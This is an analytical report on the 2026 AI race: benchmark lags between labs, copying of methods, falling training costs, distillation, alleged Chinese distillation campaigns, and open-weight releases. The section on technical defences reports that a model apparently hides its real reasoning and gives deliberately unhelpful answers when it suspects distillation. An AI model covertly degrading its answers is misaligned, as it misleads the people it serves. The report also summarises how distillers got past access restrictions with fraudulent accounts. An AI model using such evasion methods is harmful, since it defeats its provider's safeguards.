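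In September, Mozilla estimated that Chinese open models lagged by about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from the same site, warned of a lag of up to nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and better defences against distillation.

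The nine months are a projection of what might happen if these measures slow Chinese developers down. The article's main measurement is the Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index, and Tom's Hardware says that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the new benchmarks. A revision affects the gap less if it changes all models' scores by similar amounts. For example, between two editions of Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 1.9 points and GPT-5.2 gained 1.7, so the gap barely changed.

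The timing of the comparison also made the gap look large. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models within ten days that month. A new flagship immediately widens the gap in points but not the lag in months, which is counted from the date the frontier first reached the follower's score. The 18-point gap is therefore compatible with Raschka's finding that the same Kimi model was only about three months behind. His figure is one person's calculation, though, and depends on the scores he chose.

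Epoch's October study is better evidence that the gap is widening, at least in cybersecurity. Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier, while AISI had estimated four to seven months for earlier models. Tom's Hardware cites the study as showing a gap in "intelligence", but it covers only cyber skills. Epoch built its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. AISI used different tests, so the two results alone don't establish a trend. A longer lag in October would still make sense, because the frontier jumped in April and the lag grows every day until an open model matches that jump.

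### Leads between American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's May 2026 index scores, the top place changed hands four times in 107 days. Google took it from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Google regained it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, then lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Leads used to last longer. GPT-4, released in 2023, stayed at the top of the index for a record length of time, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

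Some of these changes may be noise. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only about a point apart, and Epoch's range for each model is about ten points wide. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so a one-point gap is less than a month of progress.

The method for measuring followers also applies to American companies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, with a score of 156.2. Google had taken the frontier past that score on 19 February, so Anthropic was 56 days behind by this measure. But that month Anthropic also had Mythos Preview, a model not released to the general public that did far better than the later Claude Opus 4.8 on CAISI's cyber and software tests. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead when public scores showed it behind.

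The order was no clearer in November 2026. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, but Anthropic's own published results showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%. Greenblatt assumed a leading company could have a lead of two to nine months to spend on safety. Public scores suggest a lead of two months or less, and a company could have a longer one only in models it has not released.

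## Copying methods and waiting for costs to fall

Some followers stay within months of the frontier with far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in CAISI's tests. One reason is that AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, not on the training run that produces the finished model, and a follower that knows which experiments worked can skip many of the others.

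### What a follower can learn without the model

The simplest way to learn a leader's methods is to read its published papers, but leaders now publish much less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023.

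Competitors learn from a release that something can be done, even if no paper comes with it. Epoch AI uses the term "four minute mile" effect for the way other companies work hard to reproduce a breakthrough once one company has made it. A company that would not have risked months of compute on an uncertain idea may do so once a rival has a working product. Researchers can also look for clues about the method by studying what the product has become better at and how long it takes to answer hard questions, then try techniques that would explain what they find. They learn some of the remaining details through gossip and from staff who change employers.

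A follower may also save money by buying data later. Companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises by trial and error. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the data costs of OpenAI and Anthropic, including these environments, in the billions of dollars. A supplier that has built an environment for one customer could sell a similar one to the next for less, and better models can write training data that people used to write. Nobody outside the companies knows how large any saving would be, because the contracts are private.

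### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released preview versions of o1, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The full o1 followed in December. OpenAI did not publish its training method, yet DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, a little over four months after the preview. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Epoch AI lists o1 at 75%.

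DeepSeek also seems to have used much less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps that chips perform) for R1 and about 4 × 10^25 for o1. Epoch calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. To get it, Epoch assumed that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute.

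On that assumption, the figure for o1 is really for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. The tenfold difference therefore comes mostly from the ordinary training of two models released seven months apart, and it is poor evidence of how cheaply DeepSeek copied the reasoning step. The dates are better evidence that copying was fast. DeepSeek could move quickly because it was adding reasoning to a model it had already trained.

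Some companies may have worked out the method even faster. Epoch's article mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than five months after the announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent nearly all of that time on something other than finding the method. As with o3, OpenAI probably had o1 for some time before announcing it, which would make the true lags longer.

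### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It far outperformed its rivals at CASP14, a 2020 prediction contest. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it less than seven months later with a system called RoseTTAFold.

The RoseTTAFold team knew broadly that AlphaFold 2 took in sets of related protein sequences, used attention (a way for a network to weigh which parts of its input matter to each other), and predicted the structure in a single trained system. They did not know the specific architecture, the quantities DeepMind had trained the network to minimise, or its training innovations. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

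RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 graphics chips. Epoch estimates this took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half its estimate of 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold's average score for structural similarity was 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Compute could explain part of the difference, but Epoch's author guesses that AlphaFold 2 also used its compute more efficiently. Knowing the outline of DeepMind's method therefore helped the academics get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's score in half a year. The details they lacked probably account for some of the ten-point gap, and they later got those details from DeepMind's paper.

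### Why cheaper training need not close the gap

Followers also gain by waiting, because the cost of reaching any given level falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues split this fall into two parts. Hardware gets cheaper, so a dollar buys more operations, and algorithms get better, so each operation yields more performance. In their notation, an investment of i dollars gives performance

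p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two consequences. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance needs less and less money, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed amount of money buys more and more performance, which helps the richest developers as well.

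A simple case shows how the effects combine. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is the compute a developer has multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found roughly this pattern in language models. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both use the same methods, better methods raise both scores equally and the gap in performance never changes. The earlier formula for the time lead still applies, with effective compute in place of ideas. If the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of m each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

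T = ln 10 / ln m

years. At m = 3 this is about 25 months, and at m = 10 it is 12.

The gap in performance shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has little room to improve and everyone else catches up. But where rivals compete for the same prize, as in financial trading, a small advantage can still be worth a lot.

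Other forces widen the gap. Leaders have increased their spending faster than anyone else: GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also keep their best methods secret, so followers get some improvements later. And some improvements save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. A follower that adopts such a method at a tenth of the leader's scale therefore gets a smaller saving from it. The evidence for this is thin at the leaders' scale because, as Epoch AI notes, the paper extrapolates its results over about five orders of magnitude.

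Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first and that others will follow as costs fall. Until then, the leader and governments can prepare defences, and how long they have depends on how fast costs fall.

### How fast the cost falls

Estimates of that speed differ by a factor of almost forty. The table also gives T, the time a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to reach the leader's current level just by waiting for costs to fall.

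| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Better algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 59 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Language models from 2012 to 2023, without later fine-tuning | 3 times | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess for all training | 10 times | 12 months |
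| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | Cheapest model to reach each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 times | 10 months |
| The same post, weighted average | As above | 60 times | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The lowest figure, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, leaves out gains from better data, which may be the largest source of improvement. Epoch's figure of 3 leaves out post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful one and now also teach it to reason.

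The figure of 6 depends heavily on a few models. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, and attributed the rest of the frontier's improvement to better methods. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. Their full range runs from 1 to 50.

The two highest figures measure how quickly followers can catch up, the rate that matters most to them. In December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, distinguished catching up from progress at the frontier. For each level on a popular benchmark index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and measured how quickly the compute requirement fell. Catching up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know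 the goal is reachable and can train on the output of models that have already reached it.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. Between these two models, the training compute needed to reach a given score fell at a rate of about 40-fold a year, although the newer model used more compute to answer each question.

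The method is noisy, with rates for individual levels ranging from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. One critic suspected that two models trained with unusually wasteful amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the researcher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this but still thought the rates were too high, since later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks. Even so, the critic forecast a fall of about 13 times for the following year. The researcher settled on 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The exact rate is very uncertain, but 3 times a year looks too low for catching up.

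Cheaper chips contribute only a little to falling costs. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as it did the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The cost of using models falls much faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

None of these rates fully explains the measured lags. To stay six months behind with a tenth of the compute through falling costs alone, a follower would need costs to fall 100-fold a year. Followers that stay that close must also be gaining in other ways, such as training on leaders' outputs, raising their spending, or putting a larger share of their compute into one model.

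### Frontier results on a gaming computer

The access effect also applies to individuals. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. One such model was EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, one point below o1, released seven months earlier. But xAI's Grok 4, released six days before EXAONE, scored 87%, 12 points above o1.

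Small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so Epoch thinks the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The finding also applies only to running a model. The owner of the graphics card still depends on a company with far more compute to train the model and release its weights.

### Limits on copying

Leaders also copy methods. Large AI companies read the academic literature and can study open-weight models from smaller competitors in detail, and researchers move between large and small companies. If a new method helps both sides equally, a tenfold advantage in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods favours followers nearly enough to cancel such an advantage, and notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy what works.

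Copying also takes time, however good the information is. In Epoch's illustration, a follower learns all of a new model's methods on the day of release and then needs three months to train its own, while the leader keeps improving. A follower needs less time if it can add the new method to a model it already has, as DeepSeek did. But if it has to train a large model from scratch, better information won't shorten the run much, and it will need more chips to go faster.

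## Training on a leader's outputs, and attempts to prevent it

A follower that works out a leader's methods still has to train its own model, usually with less compute. It can get more from that compute by training on the outputs of the leader's model. The follower sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the leader's model shows its reasoning or operates software, the follower can save the reasoning and actions too. In policy debates, people call this distillation. It gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's experiments and expensive data, so the follower doesn't have to pay for all of them again. But the follower can't start until it has access to the leader's model.

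### The textbook technique

Distillation began as a way for a developer to shrink its own models. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces it to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classifier could learn from a larger one's labels. Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the terms "teacher" and "student" in 2015. In 2019, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distilled Google's language model BERT into DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller and 60% faster but kept 97% of BERT's performance.

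A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook technique, the student learns from all these probabilities. If the teacher gives token i the probability p_i and the student gives it q_i, training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ p_i ln q_i,

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher has read "The sky was" and gives 60% to "grey", 30% to "dark" and 10% to "blue". The student learns all three numbers from one example.

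A customer who buys access to a model usually sees only its text, so a follower would see just one of the three words. The follower can train its student to reduce −ln q_y, where y is the word the teacher chose. Averaged over many samples of the teacher's writing, this equals the textbook formula, so a follower can learn much the same thing from enough text alone. Epoch AI nevertheless considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on another model's text.

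### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek tested the method on its own reasoning model, R1, by training smaller models on R1's written answers. These models included four sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compiled their scores on AIME (a mathematics contest for strong school pupils), MATH (a larger set of contest problems) and the GPQA Diamond science questions. The sizes are in active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token.

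| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

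The smallest student scored nearly as well as R1 on MATH but got only a little over a third of R1's score on AIME. On GPQA, it scored only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad range of skills.

Single scores for these models are unreliable. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports GPQA scores from about 62% to 76% for repeated runs of the 32B student, with an average of 67.5% after 29 runs. DeepSeek's figure of 62.1% is near the bottom of that range, so the student may have been four points behind R1 instead of nine, although R1's score would probably also change on repeated runs.

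The students also did much worse on newer questions. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 32B student's score fell from 72.6% on the 2024 AIME to 49.6% on the 2025 contest, which took place after DeepSeek released the student. Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B fell only from 76.0% to 67.3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Qwen3 came out after the 2025 contest and its training data could have included the questions. Still, a 23-point fall suggests that part of the student's earlier score did not reflect general mathematical skill.

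The amount of data matters most for small models and hard problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared R1's students with Qwen models trained on s1K, a curated set of about a thousand worked solutions. At 32B, both scored about 60% on GPQA, but R1's student scored 83% on AIME and the s1K model scored 37%. At 1.5B, R1's student was far ahead on both tests. A few good examples can apparently bring out abilities that a large model already has, while a small model needs many more.

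### Several-fold savings, not tenfold

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given score on a particular test. Epoch AI estimates that models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score. (Pre-training is the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.) For MATH, the saving was several orders of magnitude. Epoch distrusts these figures as a guide to general ability because they differ so much between tests.

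Epoch's broader evidence suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those requiring a lot of factual knowledge.

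From this, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. If the reduction were threefold, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be at a disadvantage of a little over three to one. Epoch's figures for Olmo 3 and the mini models are in tokens and parameters, which don't convert neatly into compute, so "several-fold" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

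Collecting enough data is not very difficult. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The second figure rests on Anthropic's allegations, which nobody outside the two companies can easily check.

### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and its developer rewards successful attempts. A 32B Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning alone did significantly worse on every benchmark than a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes that distillation is economical and effective, while reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous compute and may not match the results of distillation.

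Followers usually still need reinforcement learning. R1 learned to reason that way, and according to the same paper, going beyond human ability may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A student that only imitates also sees mostly the situations its teacher got into, so the teacher's answers may not show it how to recover from an error the teacher would not have made. A model that practises by trial and error encounters its own mistakes during training. Epoch AI agrees with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, so followers still have to build the training environments and pay for the practice.

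But the leader's outputs can make that practice cheaper. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, which supplies the reward signal for reinforcement learning. It also described distillers using Claude to write large numbers of practice tasks.

A follower that saves compute by distilling a leader's model can use that compute for its own research, and Epoch AI notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that Chinese developers "can never get ahead" because they distil American models, but that is roughly right only for a developer that does nothing else.

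### The alleged campaigns

American companies and the US government have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal of security law. Anthropic published its first detailed accusations the same month, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

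Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic made further accusations against Alibaba. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on threats to its services. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September figures for each company.

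| Anthropic's disclosure | Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
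| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they can't be added together. The other rows also measure slightly different things. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July were such forwarded requests. Those exchanges could have served as training data, but they also provided answers to customers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its training systems.

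The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much capability the developers gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the accusations as a whole don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. There are estimates of distillation's value in months, including one of about six and a half that ChinaTalk cites, but they come from models of how capability depends on compute.

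In its February disclosure, Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model it was collecting data for. It also says that when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, a follower can begin learning from a new release almost immediately, and most of its remaining delay comes from training.

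Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence", using network addresses, account data that matched the profiles of company staff, and in some cases reports from other companies. However, it competes with the developers it accused, and outsiders can't inspect its records. The US government took up the accusations in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory of distilling American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that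 the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these firms' development strategy. The advisory also covers distillation of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models.

The companies have mostly not replied in public. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP. China's commerce ministry said on 9 September that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese open models. This is a defense of training on another model's outputs, but not of the companies' alleged use of fraudulent accounts.

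### Technical defences

Leading developers now try to make their models' outputs less useful for training other models. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially valuable because it shows a model trained on it how to reach the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show this reasoning in full, and Anthropic shows a summary by default. Anthropic also uses classifiers to flag requests that resemble attempts to train on its models' outputs, and may ask for identification from accounts in countries where it restricts access.

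Anthropic and OpenAI both claim large effects from their attempts to prevent distillation. ChinaTalk reports that early evidence at Anthropic suggests distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. At OpenAI, red-teamers (people who attack a company's systems to find weaknesses) used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and neither measures how much worse the followers' next models turn out, which matters most for a lead.

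Anthropic's range also covers very different outcomes. If MiniMax did obtain 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would have left it 10 billion, more than twice the amount Epoch AI thinks is needed to distil R1. A 99% cut would have left it 1 billion, a quarter of that amount. Even a 99% cut might not prevent distillation by a campaign the size of Alibaba's. At MiniMax's number of tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.2 trillion tokens, and a 99% cut would leave 12 billion. The comparison is rough because not every exchange is useful for training and the remaining tokens may lack the reasoning that made R1's answers so instructive.

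OpenAI's figure depends on how well its red-teamers imitate a determined competitor, which has more time and a commercial reason to keep trying. Workarounds exist, and Anthropic expects attackers to find more. In July, before these figures appeared, Uren (2026) published a Lawfare newsletter titled "America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem".

Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, the reasoning is nearly everything a follower could learn from. In programming, the customer has to receive the finished code, and can see much of what the model does along the way because it happens on the customer's computer. A follower can also run the code to tell good examples from bad ones. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers seem to have drawn on American models most in coding, and coding skill matters particularly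 for leads because most AI research is software work.

Some evidence suggests that stronger defences push distillers towards older models. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced generally available model at the time, but found its defences harder to get past and turned to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, so by this account the defences forced Zhipu to learn from a model at least four months old. Anthropic also says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Keeping a model private is a more reliable defence than hiding its reasoning, but the developer gives up revenue from the model meanwhile.

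Defences also affect honest customers. Techzine reports that Fable 5 conceals its real reasoning and gives deliberately unhelpful answers when it detects what looks like distillation. A developer whose legitimate work resembles distillation could get worse answers without knowing why. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* reports that Anthropic at first hid these safeguards and made them visible after developers protested.

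### Terms of service, sanctions and a bill

The companies' basic legal protection is contract. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and it says the campaigns broke both its terms of service and its regional restrictions. It says it closed the accounts, but winning damages from a foreign company that used false names would be much harder. Copyright offers little help, because American law protects works by human authors, not text that a model writes.

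Members of the House of Representatives have introduced H.R. 8283, a bill aimed at distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. There are also proposals to put Chinese distillers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with specified goods and technology. Listing a company would punish it by restricting its supplies, but would not by itself stop it from collecting a model's answers. On 9 September, a Chinese ministry still described American sanctions over distillation as a threat, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States carried it out. The State Department has instructed its staff abroad to raise the issue with other governments, TechRadar reports.

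Chinese critics argue that such measures protect the companies already in the lead. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, Tian Feng accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic accused of illicit distillation three months later. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the White House wants access to advanced AI, and competition over it, to stay aligned with American interests.

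The critics have interests of their own, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. In October 2024, OpenAI was encouraging developers to distil its models through its own service. Since then, as Techzine points out, leading companies have come to need products that rivals can't cheaply reproduce if their huge investments are to pay off. Many American businesses use Chinese models because they are cheaper, which gives them a stake on the other side. In July 2026, dozens of startups asked the Trump administration to think twice before banning or strictly limiting foreign models, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

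The effect of a law on newcomers depends on what it forbids. A rule against fake accounts and stolen payment details would not burden an honest newcomer, but a rule against training on another company's outputs would restrict even one that paid for every answer. The leaders would benefit most from this stricter rule, although they trained their own models on text that other people wrote. Anthropic argues for the stricter kind of rule partly on safety grounds, saying that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. Its February disclosure includes no test results to support this claim.

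## Open-weight releases

Followers can download a model whose weights are public and train it further, so they don't need fake accounts to learn from it. Copying a method or distilling a model helps one follower at a time, and only as far as that follower's skill and money allow. An open release brings every follower up to the same level at about the same time, including companies that could not have trained the model themselves.

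### The same floor for everyone

Suppose a follower would reach some capability by itself at time T, and the first open model with that capability appears at time T_open. The follower then has the capability at

min(T, T_open + d),

where d is the time it needs to get the open model running. If the leader gets there in month 0, its closest rival might arrive in month 2 and an open developer in month 6. A small company that would have needed 30 months now has the capability soon after month 6, while the closest rival gains nothing. The second-best company therefore determines how long the leader is alone with a capability, and the best open model determines when everyone has it.

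Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives an idea of d. Moonshot launched it through its own service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already offering it that day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Adapting the model takes longer because it is so large, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes of weights. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded shortly before the release, expected that just loading the weights would take a full server of high-end Nvidia chips, and that people might need an extra month before they could retrain the model and use it at scale. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3 still needs at least 217 gigabytes to run, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold.

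A developer can't undo an open-weight release. If Anthropic finds that people are misusing a closed model, it can change the filters, ban the users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that once weights are public, anyone can copy them, strip out the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. In early September, about a week after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the model's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads in the past month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. The download count probably includes many repeats, but deleting the original page would no longer remove the model from circulation.

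An open-weight release also gives others a starting point for better models. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. That training raised the score from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so others could have started from the same place, but they lacked Z.ai's compute and its large collection of training environments. Tests of an open model on its release day can therefore underestimate what others will eventually get out of it.

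### Why developers release weights, and why some stop

A company that is several months behind will struggle to charge a leader's price for a closed model. It can instead offer what the leader doesn't, such as low cost, privacy and the freedom to modify the model. Chan (2026) argues in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* that openness let Chinese models catch up in adoption and global reach even though they generally lag in capability. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that the five most used models on OpenRouter in July 2026 were all Chinese and open-weight. That ranking counts the text that models process, which is a poor measure of income. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said the same month that the biggest closed companies already dominate revenue from AI models.

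Some companies earn money from open models indirectly. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Alibaba hopes that developers who get used to its Qwen models will rent its cloud servers. A strong open model also helps a company hire researchers by showing them what its staff can do. The Chinese state also supports openness. Lambert and Brand report that Xi Jinping committed to it as a strategy in a speech in July 2026, though without much detail.

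These reasons weaken as a company gets closer to the frontier and spends more on each model. Meta was for years the main American company releasing large open models. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness did little harm to Meta's business because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he said the company would have to be careful about what it released, citing safety. In April 2026 Meta launched its flagship Muse Spark without publishing the weights, though it released the weights of a later model, Muse Glimmer, that August. Meta also couldn't take back the Llama models, which other developers, including Chinese ones, had already built on.

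Chinese developers have also moved both toward and away from openness since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Alibaba announced in July 2026 that its next large model would be open, then kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private in November. Tencent replaced licences that had excluded users in the European Union, the UK and South Korea with a standard permissive one. Moonshot and Z.ai kept releasing weights but tightened their terms, mainly for companies that sell access to the models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Z.ai's new terms in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

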